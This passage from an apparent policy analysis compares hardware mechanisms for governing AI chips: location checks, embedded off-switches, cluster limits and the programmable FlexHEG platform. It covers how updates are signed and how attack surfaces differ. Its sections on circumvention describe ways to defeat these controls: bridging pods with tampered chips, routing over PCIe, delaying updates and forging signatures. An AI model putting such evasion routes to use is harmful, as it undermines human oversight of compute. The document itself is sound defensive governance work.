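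The servers are cheap. In 2024 IAPS estimated that the system would need several dozen at most and cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even that is little compared with the value of the Nvidia chips smuggled into China, which a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer put at $1 billion over three months. Transformer also mentions a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, with landmarks on Google's cloud service.

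A location check cannot identify who is using a chip or for what purpose. If a Chinese company rents an H100 in Malaysia over the internet, the chip is still in Malaysia and passes the check. The check also can't locate a chip that is switched off or kept offline for security, although an official can treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate.

### An off-switch in thousands of places

Unlike a location check, an off-switch can stop a chip without anyone having to find it. In Petrie's design from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each of the thousands of security blocks performs some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, but only while it has a usage allowance:

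1. When the chip is switched on, the block's allowance is zero, so the block does nothing.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, increases its allowance by a specified amount.
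5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops until it receives another licence.

The essential operation could be as simple as sending a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When enough blocks stop doing this, the chip's results become useless. A block receives licences and outputs nonces. It needs no information about the model or the chip's location. It also needs no trusted clock, because the allowance counts operations.

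The nonce stops an owner from reusing a licence. It is 128 bits long, which makes an accidental repeat extremely unlikely. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and each block's licence were renewed twice a day for five years, the chips would use about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. A nonce has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any of the old ones is about 10^-25.

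Thousands of blocks sound expensive, but each one is tiny. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would account for

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

This is a share of the chip's transistors, which equals the share of its area only if the blocks are packed as densely as everything else. Petrie expects fitting so many blocks into the layout to be a bigger problem than the area they take up.

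This repetition is meant to reverse the attacker's usual advantage of having to find only one weak point. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them, then do the same on the next chip. Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret project with perhaps $1 billion to spend and at least 10,000 chips to unlock. His paper offers only a design and an analysis of possible attacks, so nobody yet knows how well the blocks would resist attack in a real chip.

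Unlike the location check, the off-switch does not depend on a secret inside the chip. A block needs only the authoriser's public key, which cannot be used to make licences, so the owner has nothing to extract. The risk is instead to the secret key, which the authoriser holds. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests dividing control of the key among several parties, keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

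Some blocks could work without cryptography, in case someone finds a way to break it. In one version, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, the nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain those 50. After 100 monthly licences, the owner has seen at most 5,000 bits, half of the total. The owner would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the rest. That takes roughly 2^25, or 34 million, attempts, which would last about a year if the block accepts only one a second. An attacker might read the secrets in these blocks out of the chip, so the blocks make more sense as an addition to the main design than as a replacement for it.

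A drawback of random nonces is that the chip has to send data out before it can receive a licence. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes and recognises that owners of data centres without internet connections may worry that other data could leave with it. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10 kilobytes is enough for about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Simpler licences avoid this. In the version Hodgkins and colleagues describe, each licence carries the ID of one chip and a serial number, and the chip rejects serial numbers it has already passed. The authoriser can issue such a licence without hearing from the chip, but the chip needs secure memory that keeps the last number when the power is off.

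An off-switch applies to all work on a chip, so it cannot permit medical research and block weapons research on the same chip. After the authoriser stops issuing licences, the chip keeps working until its allowance runs out. Petrie leaves open who would decide to stop issuing them, though an issuer with wide discretion could use even this simple switch to enforce many different policies. He suggests that later blocks might allow only particular models or workloads, but these would need access to information about the computation, which the basic block lacks.

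### Selling chips in fixed sets

The "fixed set" from the RAND report by Kulp and colleagues restricts groups of chips instead of individual ones. The seller assembles accelerators into a pod whose members can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Hodgkins and colleagues explain that each chip may connect only to the others in its pod, and that a hardware root of trust could protect this arrangement. The chips would also test for altered firmware or extra chips, and stop working if they detected either. The mechanism identifies the chips at the other end of a connection and allows or refuses that connection. It doesn't need to read the data the chips exchange.

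The limit works because accelerators that train one model together have to keep sharing their results. Suppose two pods are training a model with 100 billion weights and exchange a two-byte update for every weight after each step, or 200 gigabytes in all. This takes about 0.2 seconds at 900 gigabytes a second, the speed of an H100's NVLink connection, but 200 seconds if the connection between the pods carries only 1 gigabyte a second. The pods would then spend most of their time waiting, unless the computation for each step took several minutes anyway.

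The developer could respond by exchanging updates less often. With one exchange every 500 steps, the 200-second wait adds only 0.4 seconds per step, although the model may not learn as well. Researchers are working on decentralised training methods that need less communication. Hodgkins and colleagues expect progress on these methods to weaken cluster limits more than it weakens location checks or licences, neither of which depends on how chips work together.

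Owners could also get around the limit with existing hardware. An owner might send data over PCIe to the server's main processor and from there to other accelerators, which is slower than a direct connection but might be good enough. The designer could add delay to PCIe to discourage this. An owner who can tamper with a few chips might use them as a bridge and pass only the averaged updates from one pod to another. This is a serious weakness compared with the embedded off-switch, because a few compromised chips could let a whole cluster bypass the limit.

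Another difficulty is choosing which component should enforce the limit. Cluster-management software has data on how all the machines are connected, but the owner may be able to alter it. A network card or switch is harder to alter but only receives information about the devices directly connected to it. Hodgkins and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves an accelerator and limiting who gets the decryption keys. The H100 already has circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic, but NVLink would probably need its own.

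Replacing a failed chip is difficult because the new chip is not in the original set. Accelerators fail often enough in large clusters for this to matter, and Hodgkins and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem. The pod shrinks with every failure if the list of permitted chips is fixed, but if someone can change the list, an attacker may try to add chips by impersonating that person.

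The "adjustable cap" allows more freedom but carries this risk. Each chip has a cryptographic ID and checks the IDs of other chips before exchanging data with them. A regulator can raise or lower the maximum number of chips each one may connect to. The chips periodically check the current maximum and drop connections if it has fallen. An operator can replace a broken chip more easily, but the regulator has to secure the system for changing the limit remotely.

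Neither version limits the total computing a developer uses. A pod that runs four times as long can do as much arithmetic as a pod four times the size, if the model fits in its memory. The limit also does little to prevent the use of a finished model that fits within one pod, since the owner can run a separate copy on each pod.

### What keeps a mechanism to one purpose

A mechanism is hardest to repurpose when its function is fixed in circuitry. To use Petrie's security blocks for another purpose, someone would have to design and manufacture a new chip, and chips already in use would not change.

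Read-only code can achieve nearly the same thing with an ordinary processor. The processor could run any program, but the manufacturer gives it only one, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Petrie puts the public key for his off-switch in this kind of memory so that nobody can substitute a different authoriser later. The disadvantage is that nobody can correct mistakes in the code.

A mechanism may also lack the connections it would need for a second job. For a location check, IAPS asks only for a limited interface through which the chip's security hardware receives challenges and returns signatures. If that hardware cannot access the accelerator's memory or traffic, even completely new code could not make it report what a developer is training. Nor could new code turn it into an off-switch if it also has no way to interrupt the accelerator.

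These barriers may be missing in practice, because IAPS would like to use hardware already on the chips. One candidate is the system processor on Nvidia's GPUs, which reportedly has access to everything on the chip. A location check running there might need only a signing key and a network connection, but different code on the same processor could do much more.

The weakest barrier is a promise. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports Nvidia's assurance that its own tracking software, now called Fleet Intelligence, handles "read-only" data and cannot disable hardware remotely. "Read-only" means that the software collects information without changing anything on the chip, but it does not rule out changes to the software itself. The proposed US Chip Security Act would set a similar limit by law. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo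 en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Act would reveal where chips are but not disable them. Both limits hold only as long as people keep to them.

This distinction matters because a location check and an off-switch can both be added to existing chips through a firmware update. IAPS thinks the security modules in Nvidia's and AMD's current chips could probably support location checks after such an update, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* proposes the same method for operating licences. To add a licence to a chip that already checks its location, the manufacturer would have to write code that recognises the issuer's signature, counts the chip's clock cycles and stops the chip when the count runs out. The chip would also need secure memory and a counter that the owner can't reset. Some chips may already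 have these, in which case a mechanism used only to check location could be extended to switch the chip off.

However, a manufacturer that can sign new firmware can add an off-switch whether or not the chip has a location check. Software that the customer installs on the server gives the manufacturer less control, because the customer may be able to remove it and it may not be able to alter the chip's firmware. An owner who fears an off-switch therefore has more reason to ask who can sign the firmware and what that firmware can access than whether the chip has a location check.

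Even a component with one fixed function can make the chip around it more adaptable. For example, engineers could build the security module in CNAS's proposal entirely from fixed circuits. But the module forces owners to install updates, so whoever signs the updates could impose new rules on the chip.

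## How rules are updated, and what this gains when objectives change

The main argument for building a programmable platform is that the update authority can replace a rule in chips that are already in use. How much this helps depends on how long an update takes from start to finish, and how long the same change would take with new chips.

### One rule change, from draft to device

Suppose that five states together form the update authority for a large number of FlexHEG devices, and that the current rules only count operations. The states now want every training run above 10^25 operations to pause at regular intervals for an agreed test of the model's capabilities, and to continue only if the score is below a set limit. Petrie and colleagues include this among the rules that a platform might enforce. The change would go through six steps:

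1. **Drafting.** Programmers write the rule as a policy module. They have to express it in terms that the guarantee processor can check, so "too dangerous" becomes a score on a particular test.
2. **Review.** Experts from each state examine the code. Dalrymple would make policies public, although the test questions could stay secret.
3. **Signing.** Each state that approves uses its secret key to sign a hash of the finished program.
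4. **Delivery.** The states publish the program and the signatures. An owner whose data centre has no internet connection can bring them in on a disk.
5. **Checking signatures.** The guarantee processor has held the five states' public keys since its assembly. It calculates the hash for itself, ignores signatures from anyone else, counts each signer once, and accepts the program when it reaches the required number.
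6. **Checking the version.** The device compares the program's version number with a number in its secure memory, and rejects the program if it is out of date.

The last four steps resemble what a phone does when it installs an update from its manufacturer. The main differences are that a phone needs only the manufacturer's signature and that its owner usually wants the update. Petrie and Aarne set out the signature check in about a page of code. Drafting and review are likely to be much slower. Petrie and colleagues admit that continually adjusting the checks as AI technology changes may be slow and expensive, and hope that AI programming tools will lower the cost. Nobody has measured how long these steps take, since no platform is in use.

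Some changes need more agreement than others. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a new program might require a large majority of signers, while a smaller majority could change a number within a range everyone has already accepted. An update could also change the list of signers. Dalrymple wants this so that one state or a few could start the system and others could join later without new hardware.

The version check stops an owner from installing the new rules, getting an attestation that he has done so, and then putting the old rules back. But it creates another opportunity to cheat. As *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, a state could quietly delay the update until its rivals have installed it. The rivals could not go back to the old rules, so for a while only the late state could break the new rule.

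### What happens if the owner refuses

If the devices are only for verification, the owner is free to refuse an update, because his attestations will show which version of the rules he followed. The other states can then decide how to respond.

Enforcing updates requires a deadline. In the basic scheme of *International Security Applications*, each ruleset expires after a set period, tracked by a clock in the device, and the device locks if the owner has not installed a newer ruleset by then. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the device needs a periodic operating licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules. If the owner has not updated, the chips stay blocked even with a genuine licence. The device could measure the licence period by counting the chip's clock cycles instead of the time, but the owner could then save up cycles by leaving a chip idle, so the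 authority might also need reports of how much the chips are used.

The usual suggestion is a three-month cycle. An owner who renewed a three-month licence just before the states approved the new test could ignore the test for almost three months. If renewal dates are spread evenly and every owner waits until the last day, the average delay is about six weeks. *International Security Applications* suggests lifetimes of perhaps one month for the earliest firmware, so that bugs can't persist for long, and longer lifetimes as the firmware becomes stable. If AI developed very quickly, the signers could shorten them again.

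Dalrymple wants the authority to be able to change policies much faster, perhaps every 10 minutes, so that it could respond to an AI catastrophe in progress. A device with three-month rules could keep running under them for weeks after an emergency rule was issued, so permissions would also have to expire every few minutes. A chip with ten-minute permissions would need 52,560 renewals a year, and it would stop whenever renewals failed to arrive for more than ten minutes. Five governments couldn't review an emergency rule in ten minutes, so they would have to agree beforehand on which events should trigger which rules.

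*Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way of governing AI agents, instead divides the work between two processes. A slow online process signs licences that contain a budget and an expiry date, and a fast process on the chip enforces them offline. The paper requires that the chip never depend on reaching the governing body while it runs a model. Three-month licences fit this requirement much better than ten-minute ones.

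### How many signatures to require

The more signatures a device requires, the harder it is to forge an update and the easier it is to block a genuine one. Take an illustrative case with five signers who act independently. Each signer's key has a 5 per cent chance of falling into an attacker's hands, and each signer has an 80 per cent chance of consenting to a proposed rule. If the device requires three signatures, an attacker can forge an update when he has at least three keys. The chance of this is

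10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. Replacing 0.05 with 0.8 and 0.95 with 0.2 gives the chance that at least three signers consent, which is 94 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for every possible requirement.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can forge an update | Chance that a proposed rule passes |
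|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 99.97% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 33% |

Requiring five signatures instead of three makes forgery about 3,700 times less likely, but forgery was already rare with three, and two out of three proposals fail with five. On these numbers, requiring three or four looks sensible.

The numbers depend heavily on independence, though. Suppose all five states kept their keys in the same model of security device, and there was a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposed every key. The chance of forging three signatures would rise to about 1.1 per cent, nearly ten times the figure in the table, and requiring all five signatures would hardly reduce it. (The other ways of attacking the update path belong to the discussion of attack surface.)

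States' decisions to consent are not independent either, because allies tend to vote together. With a 3-of-5 rule, three allies could slow down a type of chip used mainly by a fourth state. *International Security Applications* therefore expects each major state to insist on enough votes to block a rule alone. It puts this number at n − k, where k of the n votes pass a rule. That is one vote too few, since a state with two of five votes can't stop the other three. The conclusion still seems right to me to the extent that any state strong enough to demand a veto would do so. Passing a rule would then require unanimity again, as in the bottom row of the table.

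Giving every signer a veto lets the one least worried about a risk decide how strict the rules are, and adding more signers makes agreement slower. If the rules expire before the five states agree on a new ruleset, every device locks, which in the illustrative case would happen in 67 per cent of cycles. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes letting a smaller number of signers extend the current rules. If three of the five can do this, and each again consents with a probability of 80 per cent, the chance of having neither a new ruleset nor an extension is 0.67 × 0.06, or about 4 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because a state that refused an extension would be locking its own chips too.

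However, a state might publicly approve a stricter rule and then secretly help to extend the old one for its own data centres. A state can easily prove that it signed something, but proving that it signed nothing else would require evidence from every device that holds its key. One suggestion is to keep each key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature it makes, so that it can't sign two conflicting updates. The details need further research.

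### The rules a device falls back on

A device that misses a deadline could switch to a baseline ruleset, which is less severe than locking it. This is a simple and fairly restrictive set of rules that takes over when the full ruleset or the licence expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could allow any computation in a small cluster with only a slow connection to the outside world, on the grounds that a malicious user could get that much computing power elsewhere. It could also allow particular jobs that the authorities have signed as safe, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place.

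The baseline works like a bill of rights, because the update authority can't take these permissions away. It also makes disagreement less dangerous. If hospitals and banks can keep running approved models after the rules expire, the states have less need for extensions, and a state that loses a vote can fall back on the baseline instead of accepting the new rule. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips for running finished models might operate without a licence, and only developers would apply for one. A major state would still be unlikely to accept a baseline that kept it out of frontier research indefinitely.

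Nobody can force owners to update rules they have a permanent right to use, so a security flaw in the baseline is permanent unless owners cooperate. Irrevocable approvals are similarly risky, because people may not discover how a model can be misused until long after its release. Petrie and Aarne add that it is hard to choose how strict the baseline should be, because a generous one leaves the authority with little control and a very strict one is almost the same as no baseline. Early FlexHEG devices would probably have to do without a baseline and simply lock.

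### Rules that limit future rules

A baseline protects certain uses of a chip. Dalrymple originally proposed a more ambitious ruleset that would restrict what later rulesets could contain. An owner could then accept a device knowing that no majority of signers could later make it report on him. In his February 2025 talk, Dalrymple still wanted updates that irreversibly narrow the range of future policies, so that the authority could make believable promises.

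Two months later Petrie and colleagues, with Dalrymple among them, judged that this was "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. The device would need a bottom layer of firmware that checks every new ruleset against the promised limits. Nobody could change this layer, so the designers would have to get it right the first time. They would also need a formal language for writing rules, and would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" or "reporting to the authorities" in it. A language rich enough to express many useful policies would make it hard to prove what a rule can do.

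A definition could have loopholes. If the bottom layer forbids any rule that makes the device send data to the authorities, the authorities could instead require a monthly licence and issue it only to owners who send in a report themselves. The device sends nothing, so the new rule passes the check, but owners still have to report. Even with a perfect definition, the people who write the first ruleset might choose not to limit their own power.

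A ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter, is easier to build. Designers can get almost the same effect by leaving out forced updates, since owners will then install only the updates that benefit them. A ratchet might suit a world that had just had a serious AI accident, where the signers could begin by banning every large workload and add exceptions as they learned what was safe. In most other circumstances it is too limiting, because regulators usually want to start with light rules and tighten them if evidence of a danger appears. A ratchet would prevent them from doing that, and from making owners fix a security flaw.

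Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to keep to the spirit of the original idea is to use the devices only for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments, and never to force updates. States can still adapt by writing new tests and asking each other to run them, and an owner who declines reveals nothing beyond the refusal. However, states cannot impose a new restriction on someone who doesn't want it.

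### How long new chips would take

If a chip's rules can't be updated, a new rule may have to wait for new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a change to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones launched, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

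The displacement figure draws on data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In its table of Nvidia's AI chips, the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, rose from 3 per cent of total computing power in the first quarter of 2023 to 77 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. The total was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, so older chips soon made up a small part of it. If that growth continued and every new chip carried a mechanism, the share held by chips without one would fall to 10 per cent after 2.8 years and to 4 per cent after 3.9. These times happen to be close to the two ends of Petrie and Aarne's range.

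Newer figures change the estimate only slightly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed stock grows at the same rate, the older chips would fall to 10 per cent of it after 2.5 years and 4 per cent after 3.5, which would make the total about 3.5 to 7.5 years. A slowdown would matter more, because at 1.5-fold growth a year the older chips would take 5.7 years to fall to 10 per cent. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has been slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

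Sales turn over faster than the installed stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that by January 2026 the B300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, accounted for most of the AI computing power Nvidia was selling. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the H100 had dropped below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. These sales figures don't test the estimate of 1 to 4 years for changing the designs, which is the weaker half of the calculation. Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, and Petrie and Aarne rely on unnamed sources who say that a major change takes three years.

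The total may also be too low, because old chips can stay in use even as their share falls. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's older Ampere chips still had almost as much computing power as all of its AI chips together had two years earlier. The world's stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, so a tenth of it would equal 1.5 million H100s, more than 90 times the cluster that trained Llama 3. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that chips that cannot attest to anything will stay in use for a substantial period even if every new chip can.

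Nvidia's chips are also only part of the stock. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped Google's TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. It estimates that about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, some of it in Chinese-made chips. Nvidia's product cycle is a poor guide to how soon the other chips would be replaced.

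This wait applies to a platform too. If it needs new circuits on the accelerator, the first rule arrives no sooner than a purpose-bound mechanism would, and probably later, because the platform is harder to build. A manufacturer that began work in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne published their estimate, would not have displaced its older chips before the end of 2028. They think firmware or added parts could cut deployment to 2 to 4 years if integration is simple. A platform saves time from the second rule onward, because that rule can reach existing devices within one licence period after the signers approve it.

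Updating a purpose-bound mechanism does not always require new chips. A manufacturer may be able to change the mechanism in firmware within months, and an exporter can adjust the number in a cluster limit without changing any code. The platform's advantage is greatest when the new rule needs a different function and the existing mechanism is in fixed circuitry.

### Two changes in American policy

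American export rules for chips are a real example of changing requirements. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which kept the performance but had slower connections. In October 2023, when the bureau asked for hardware limits on training, it also dropped the connection-speed test, which brought both chips under the restrictions.

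An update could have dealt with part of this change. The new threshold applied to future sales but not to the H800s already in China. If those chips had contained FlexHEG devices, with the United States as update authority, a new policy module could have limited the size of training runs on them. An adjustable cluster limit could have done something similar. But neither would necessarily have been able to slow a chip down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that export controls set one fixed limit for a whole chip, and that most proposed mechanisms can only allow or block its use. The paper calls for circuits that can slow a chip down by degrees and only when necessary, which would have to be built into the chip because an update can't add them.

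In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Framework widened the objective from controlling chips to also controlling the weights of advanced models. Petrie and colleagues explain that approved operators in a middle group of countries would have had to meet extensive security requirements from 2026 when they ran such models. One requirement was that the weights be accessible only through a "narrow, well-defined API" (a restricted interface), so that even an employee with physical access couldn't steal them.

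A policy module that kept the weights encrypted could have met much of this requirement, but only on hardware that already had an interlock on every route out of the chip and an enclosure to protect the keys. A location check or a cluster limit would not have helped. In May 2025, the government announced that it was rescinding the framework it had published four months earlier. An update authority could have withdrawn the module just as quickly, while a manufacturer that had started to redesign its chips would have wasted the work.

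These three decisions came 12, 15 and 4 months after the ones before them. Only the most optimistic estimate of the time needed to change a chip design fits within any of those intervals, and none of them leaves time for the new chips to replace the old ones. This is good evidence that policy can change faster than hardware, but it comes from a single government acting alone. A group of rival states would probably change its policy less often.

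The operating licence is the strongest alternative to the platform in both cases. Its issuer could have made renewal depend on a limit on training in 2023, and on the security of model weights in 2025, without changing anything in the chip. But to check whether the owner meets the conditions, the issuer has to send inspectors or ask for records, whereas a platform can check some conditions on the device and report only the result. The platform's adaptability is therefore most useful where owners refuse inspections, as between rival states, and much less useful where a regulator can visit.

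### What an update cannot supply

New code can make better use of the measurements a device already takes, but it cannot add a sensor or a connection. A guarantee processor on the network card cannot monitor NVLink traffic, whatever code it runs. Nor can an update add memory or speed to a processor that has too little for a demanding test. Designers therefore have to guess at future needs before they build the device. Dalrymple, for example, wants devices to include hardware for signatures that could withstand a quantum computer, because the need may arise during the device's lifetime.

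Political agreement may take longer than any of the engineering. Suppose the states need two years to agree on a rule. With a platform, the rule is in force everywhere about three months later, or 2.25 years after the talks began. If the rule instead requires new chips, and designers wait for the agreement before they start, it takes 5.7 to 9.9 years from the start of the talks. If designers start when the talks do, it takes 3.7 to 7.9 years, and the platform saves between 1.5 and 5.7 years. If they start then but the talks last five years, the platform saves at most 2.7 years, and nothing if the new chips are ready first. But designers who start early have to guess what the states will agree on, and if they guess wrong they must start over.

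## How programmability changes the attack surface

An attack surface is the set of points at which an adversary can try to make a system fail. A programmable platform has a larger one than a purpose-bound mechanism because it contains more code, accepts more kinds of input and has access to more of the chip. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended "economy of mechanism", which means keeping anything that protects a system as small and simple as possible. They reasoned that normal use doesn't reveal unintended ways into a system, so someone has to examine the whole design, which is practical only if the design is small. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* likewise says that a simpler design is easier to test and validate.

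Economy of mechanism makes a compromise less likely. Saltzer and Schroeder's separate principle of least privilege limits the damage from errors and compromises by giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Even if a location check and a guarantee processor were equally easy to break, a thief would get a chip's identity from the first and possibly a whole model from the second.

| | Location check | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG |
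|---|---|---|---|
| What has to work correctly | Key storage, signing code and whatever else runs on the same processor | The circuitry in each security block | The guarantee processor, its firmware, the policy modules, the encryption and the enclosure |
| Update path | The chipmaker's firmware updates, or none | None; blocks accept only licences | Updates signed by the update authority |
| What a compromise gives the attacker | The chip's identity | Unlicensed use, or a way to stop or corrupt the chip's work | The workload, and the ability to sign false claims about it |
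| Reach of one design flaw | Every chip with that firmware | Every chip with that block design | Every device with that firmware, perhaps on several makers' chips |

### How much has to work correctly

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and code that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the off-switch it is very small, because each security block has fewer than 40,000 transistors and runs no software. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats everything outside the block as untrusted, so the logic that collects the blocks' requests and brings back licences is not part of the trusted computing base. If that logic fails, the chip stops, but nobody gains a licence.

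A location check requires little of the chip because the landmark does the timing. But if the check runs on a processor that has other jobs, a flaw in any of that processor's code might expose the signing key. IAPS prefers to use hardware already on the chip, which makes the check cheap to deploy but gives it a large trusted computing base. A mechanism with a narrow purpose can therefore still lack the simplicity that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

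FlexHEG has far more functions that must work correctly. The guarantee processor has to read logs from other devices, exchange encryption keys, keep time, generate random numbers and interpret the developer's description of the computation. Much of the processor's input comes from the party under inspection. Small mistakes can also be serious. Petrie and Aarne suggest a common encryption method that requires a new number for every message, and they warn that repeating a number even once could expose the secret key.

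No complete platform exists, so nobody has published a line count for one. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have 1/192 of an accelerator's computing power. As a very rough hardware comparison, the same share of the H100's 80 billion transistors would be about 417 million, or 10,000 times as many as in a security block. This overstates how much harder the processor would be to check, because many of its transistors would be in repetitive arithmetic circuits. The code is probably the bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne allow four person-years to write the basic compliance checks and at least ten more to explore sophisticated ones, in addition to the work of recording the computation.

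Each check is also a new opportunity for error. An attacker who finds a forbidden job that a policy module misclassifies as allowed can run it without breaking any security. The off-switch has almost no equivalent weakness, since a block does not need to classify jobs.

### What the update path adds

Requiring several signatures protects an update from someone who steals one or two keys, but does less against a flaw that every signer overlooks. An attacker might alter the program after the experts have reviewed its source code and before the states sign it. The states could detect this by each compiling the program and comparing the results. A weakness in the source code itself is harder to catch. Petrie and Aarne expect that states subject to verification may help design the system and could hide subtle weaknesses in components too complex for mathematical proof.

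A forged update could also have lasting effects, because it can change the list of signers and might shut out the legitimate authority. By contrast, a forged licence for an off-switch would only add to one block's usage allowance. Theft of the authoriser's secret key, however, is harder to recover from with an off-switch, because nobody can replace the matching public key in its circuitry. A platform could switch to a new key, provided the legitimate signers still controlled the update path.

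In both designs, an attacker who wants to cause disruption can also block genuine messages. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days at a time to allow time to restore communications, if necessary by satellite or by carrying a disk to the site. A mechanism that only verifies location is less exposed to this attack, because the chip keeps working if a challenge never reaches it.

### What a successful attacker gains

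An attacker who extracts a location key can fake the chip's position but learns nothing about the models it runs. Defeating an off-switch only lets the attacker use the chip.

Because the chip depends on its security blocks, a faulty or malicious block could itself stop legitimate work or corrupt its results. Petrie's security goals include preventing both, and preventing the blocks from secretly sending data out.

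With FlexHEG, an attacker may be able to read the model's weights, the data passing between chips, and the months of logs that Petrie and Aarne want each device to store. If the device can block operations, the attacker can also interrupt the work. Petrie and Aarne also worry about subtler sabotage, in which a backdoor introduces occasional errors to slow a rival's research. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

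A programmable platform can also protect data that is exposed today. Its encrypted links would stop someone who tapped a data centre's cables from reading a model's weights as they passed between accelerators. A FlexHEG device might make its owner more secure against thieves but less secure against the government that approved the device. Designers could reduce the risk from the government by giving each policy module only the measurements it needs. For example, a module that counts operations does not need to read the weights.

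### One design on many chips

The number of chips that share a design matters because some attacks have to be repeated on every chip and others do not. Suppose it costs $10 million to discover either a physical attack or a firmware flaw. The physical attack then costs another $10,000 per chip, while the firmware flaw costs almost nothing to use again. These figures are invented, but they show the difference for an attacker who needs 10,000 chips:

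physical attack: $10 million + 10,000 × $10,000 = $110 million

firmware flaw: $10 million + 10,000 × $0 = $10 million.

An attacker who needs only one chip, for example to steal a model's weights, faces about the same difficulty whether the attack scales to other chips or must be repeated on each one. Preventing attacks that scale therefore matters most for limits on training, where an attacker needs many chips. Giving every chip its own key helps prevent such attacks only if the attacker has to extract the keys physically. If a flaw in shared firmware reveals the keys, the attacker can use it to collect them all.

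A flaw in a programmable platform that works with many kinds of accelerator can affect more chips than a flaw in one maker's purpose-bound mechanism. But makers of purpose-bound mechanisms also reuse their designs, so a flaw in a single-function mechanism can still affect many chips.

### Flaws that vendors could and could not repair

The closest widespread precedent for a guarantee processor is Intel's Management Engine, a small computer inside many Intel chips that runs its own firmware separately from the main processor. Petrie and Aarne describe it as a related but closed design. In November 2017, after outside researchers found problems, Intel (2017) reviewed the engine and two similar products and disclosed eight flaws affecting the first eight generations of Core processors. The flaws were memory-handling errors and failures to keep programs away from privileged data. An attacker could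 run code hidden from the user and the operating system, or impersonate the engine and so undermine attestation. Exploiting seven of the flaws required local or physical access to the machine.

Intel could repair most of this. It released corrected firmware for computer makers to pass on, but planned none for two older versions it no longer supported. It also supplied a tool for renewing a machine's keys after the update. Renewing the keys would matter for a governance platform, because a stolen attestation key remains compromised after the code is corrected.

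In 2018 Intel reported another flaw, which let someone with physical access bypass the engine's protection against the reuse of old data. Licence counters and version checks rely on the same kind of protection. Intel later patched most of another group of flaws, but instead of patching one affected product, it discontinued it. That product was a kit that developers used to write small programs to run inside the engine. Fujitsu's *2025.1 Intel® Security Advisory* announces updates for further flaws in Intel's remote-management technology. Intel's record of repair is good, but this history also shows that new flaws can keep turning up in a complex security processor for years.

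The same engine has had a flaw that no update can remove. Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* describes an error in read-only memory, present in most Intel chipsets of the previous five years, that could allow an attacker to extract a key undetectably and forge attestations. IT Pro's *Intel ‘unable to fix’ critical hardware-encoded CPU flaw* reports Intel's response that an attacker would need physical access and specialised equipment, and that it had released mitigations. Both accounts can be right, because new firmware may make the error harder to reach but cannot change the read-only code. Intel planned no new release for some older versions.

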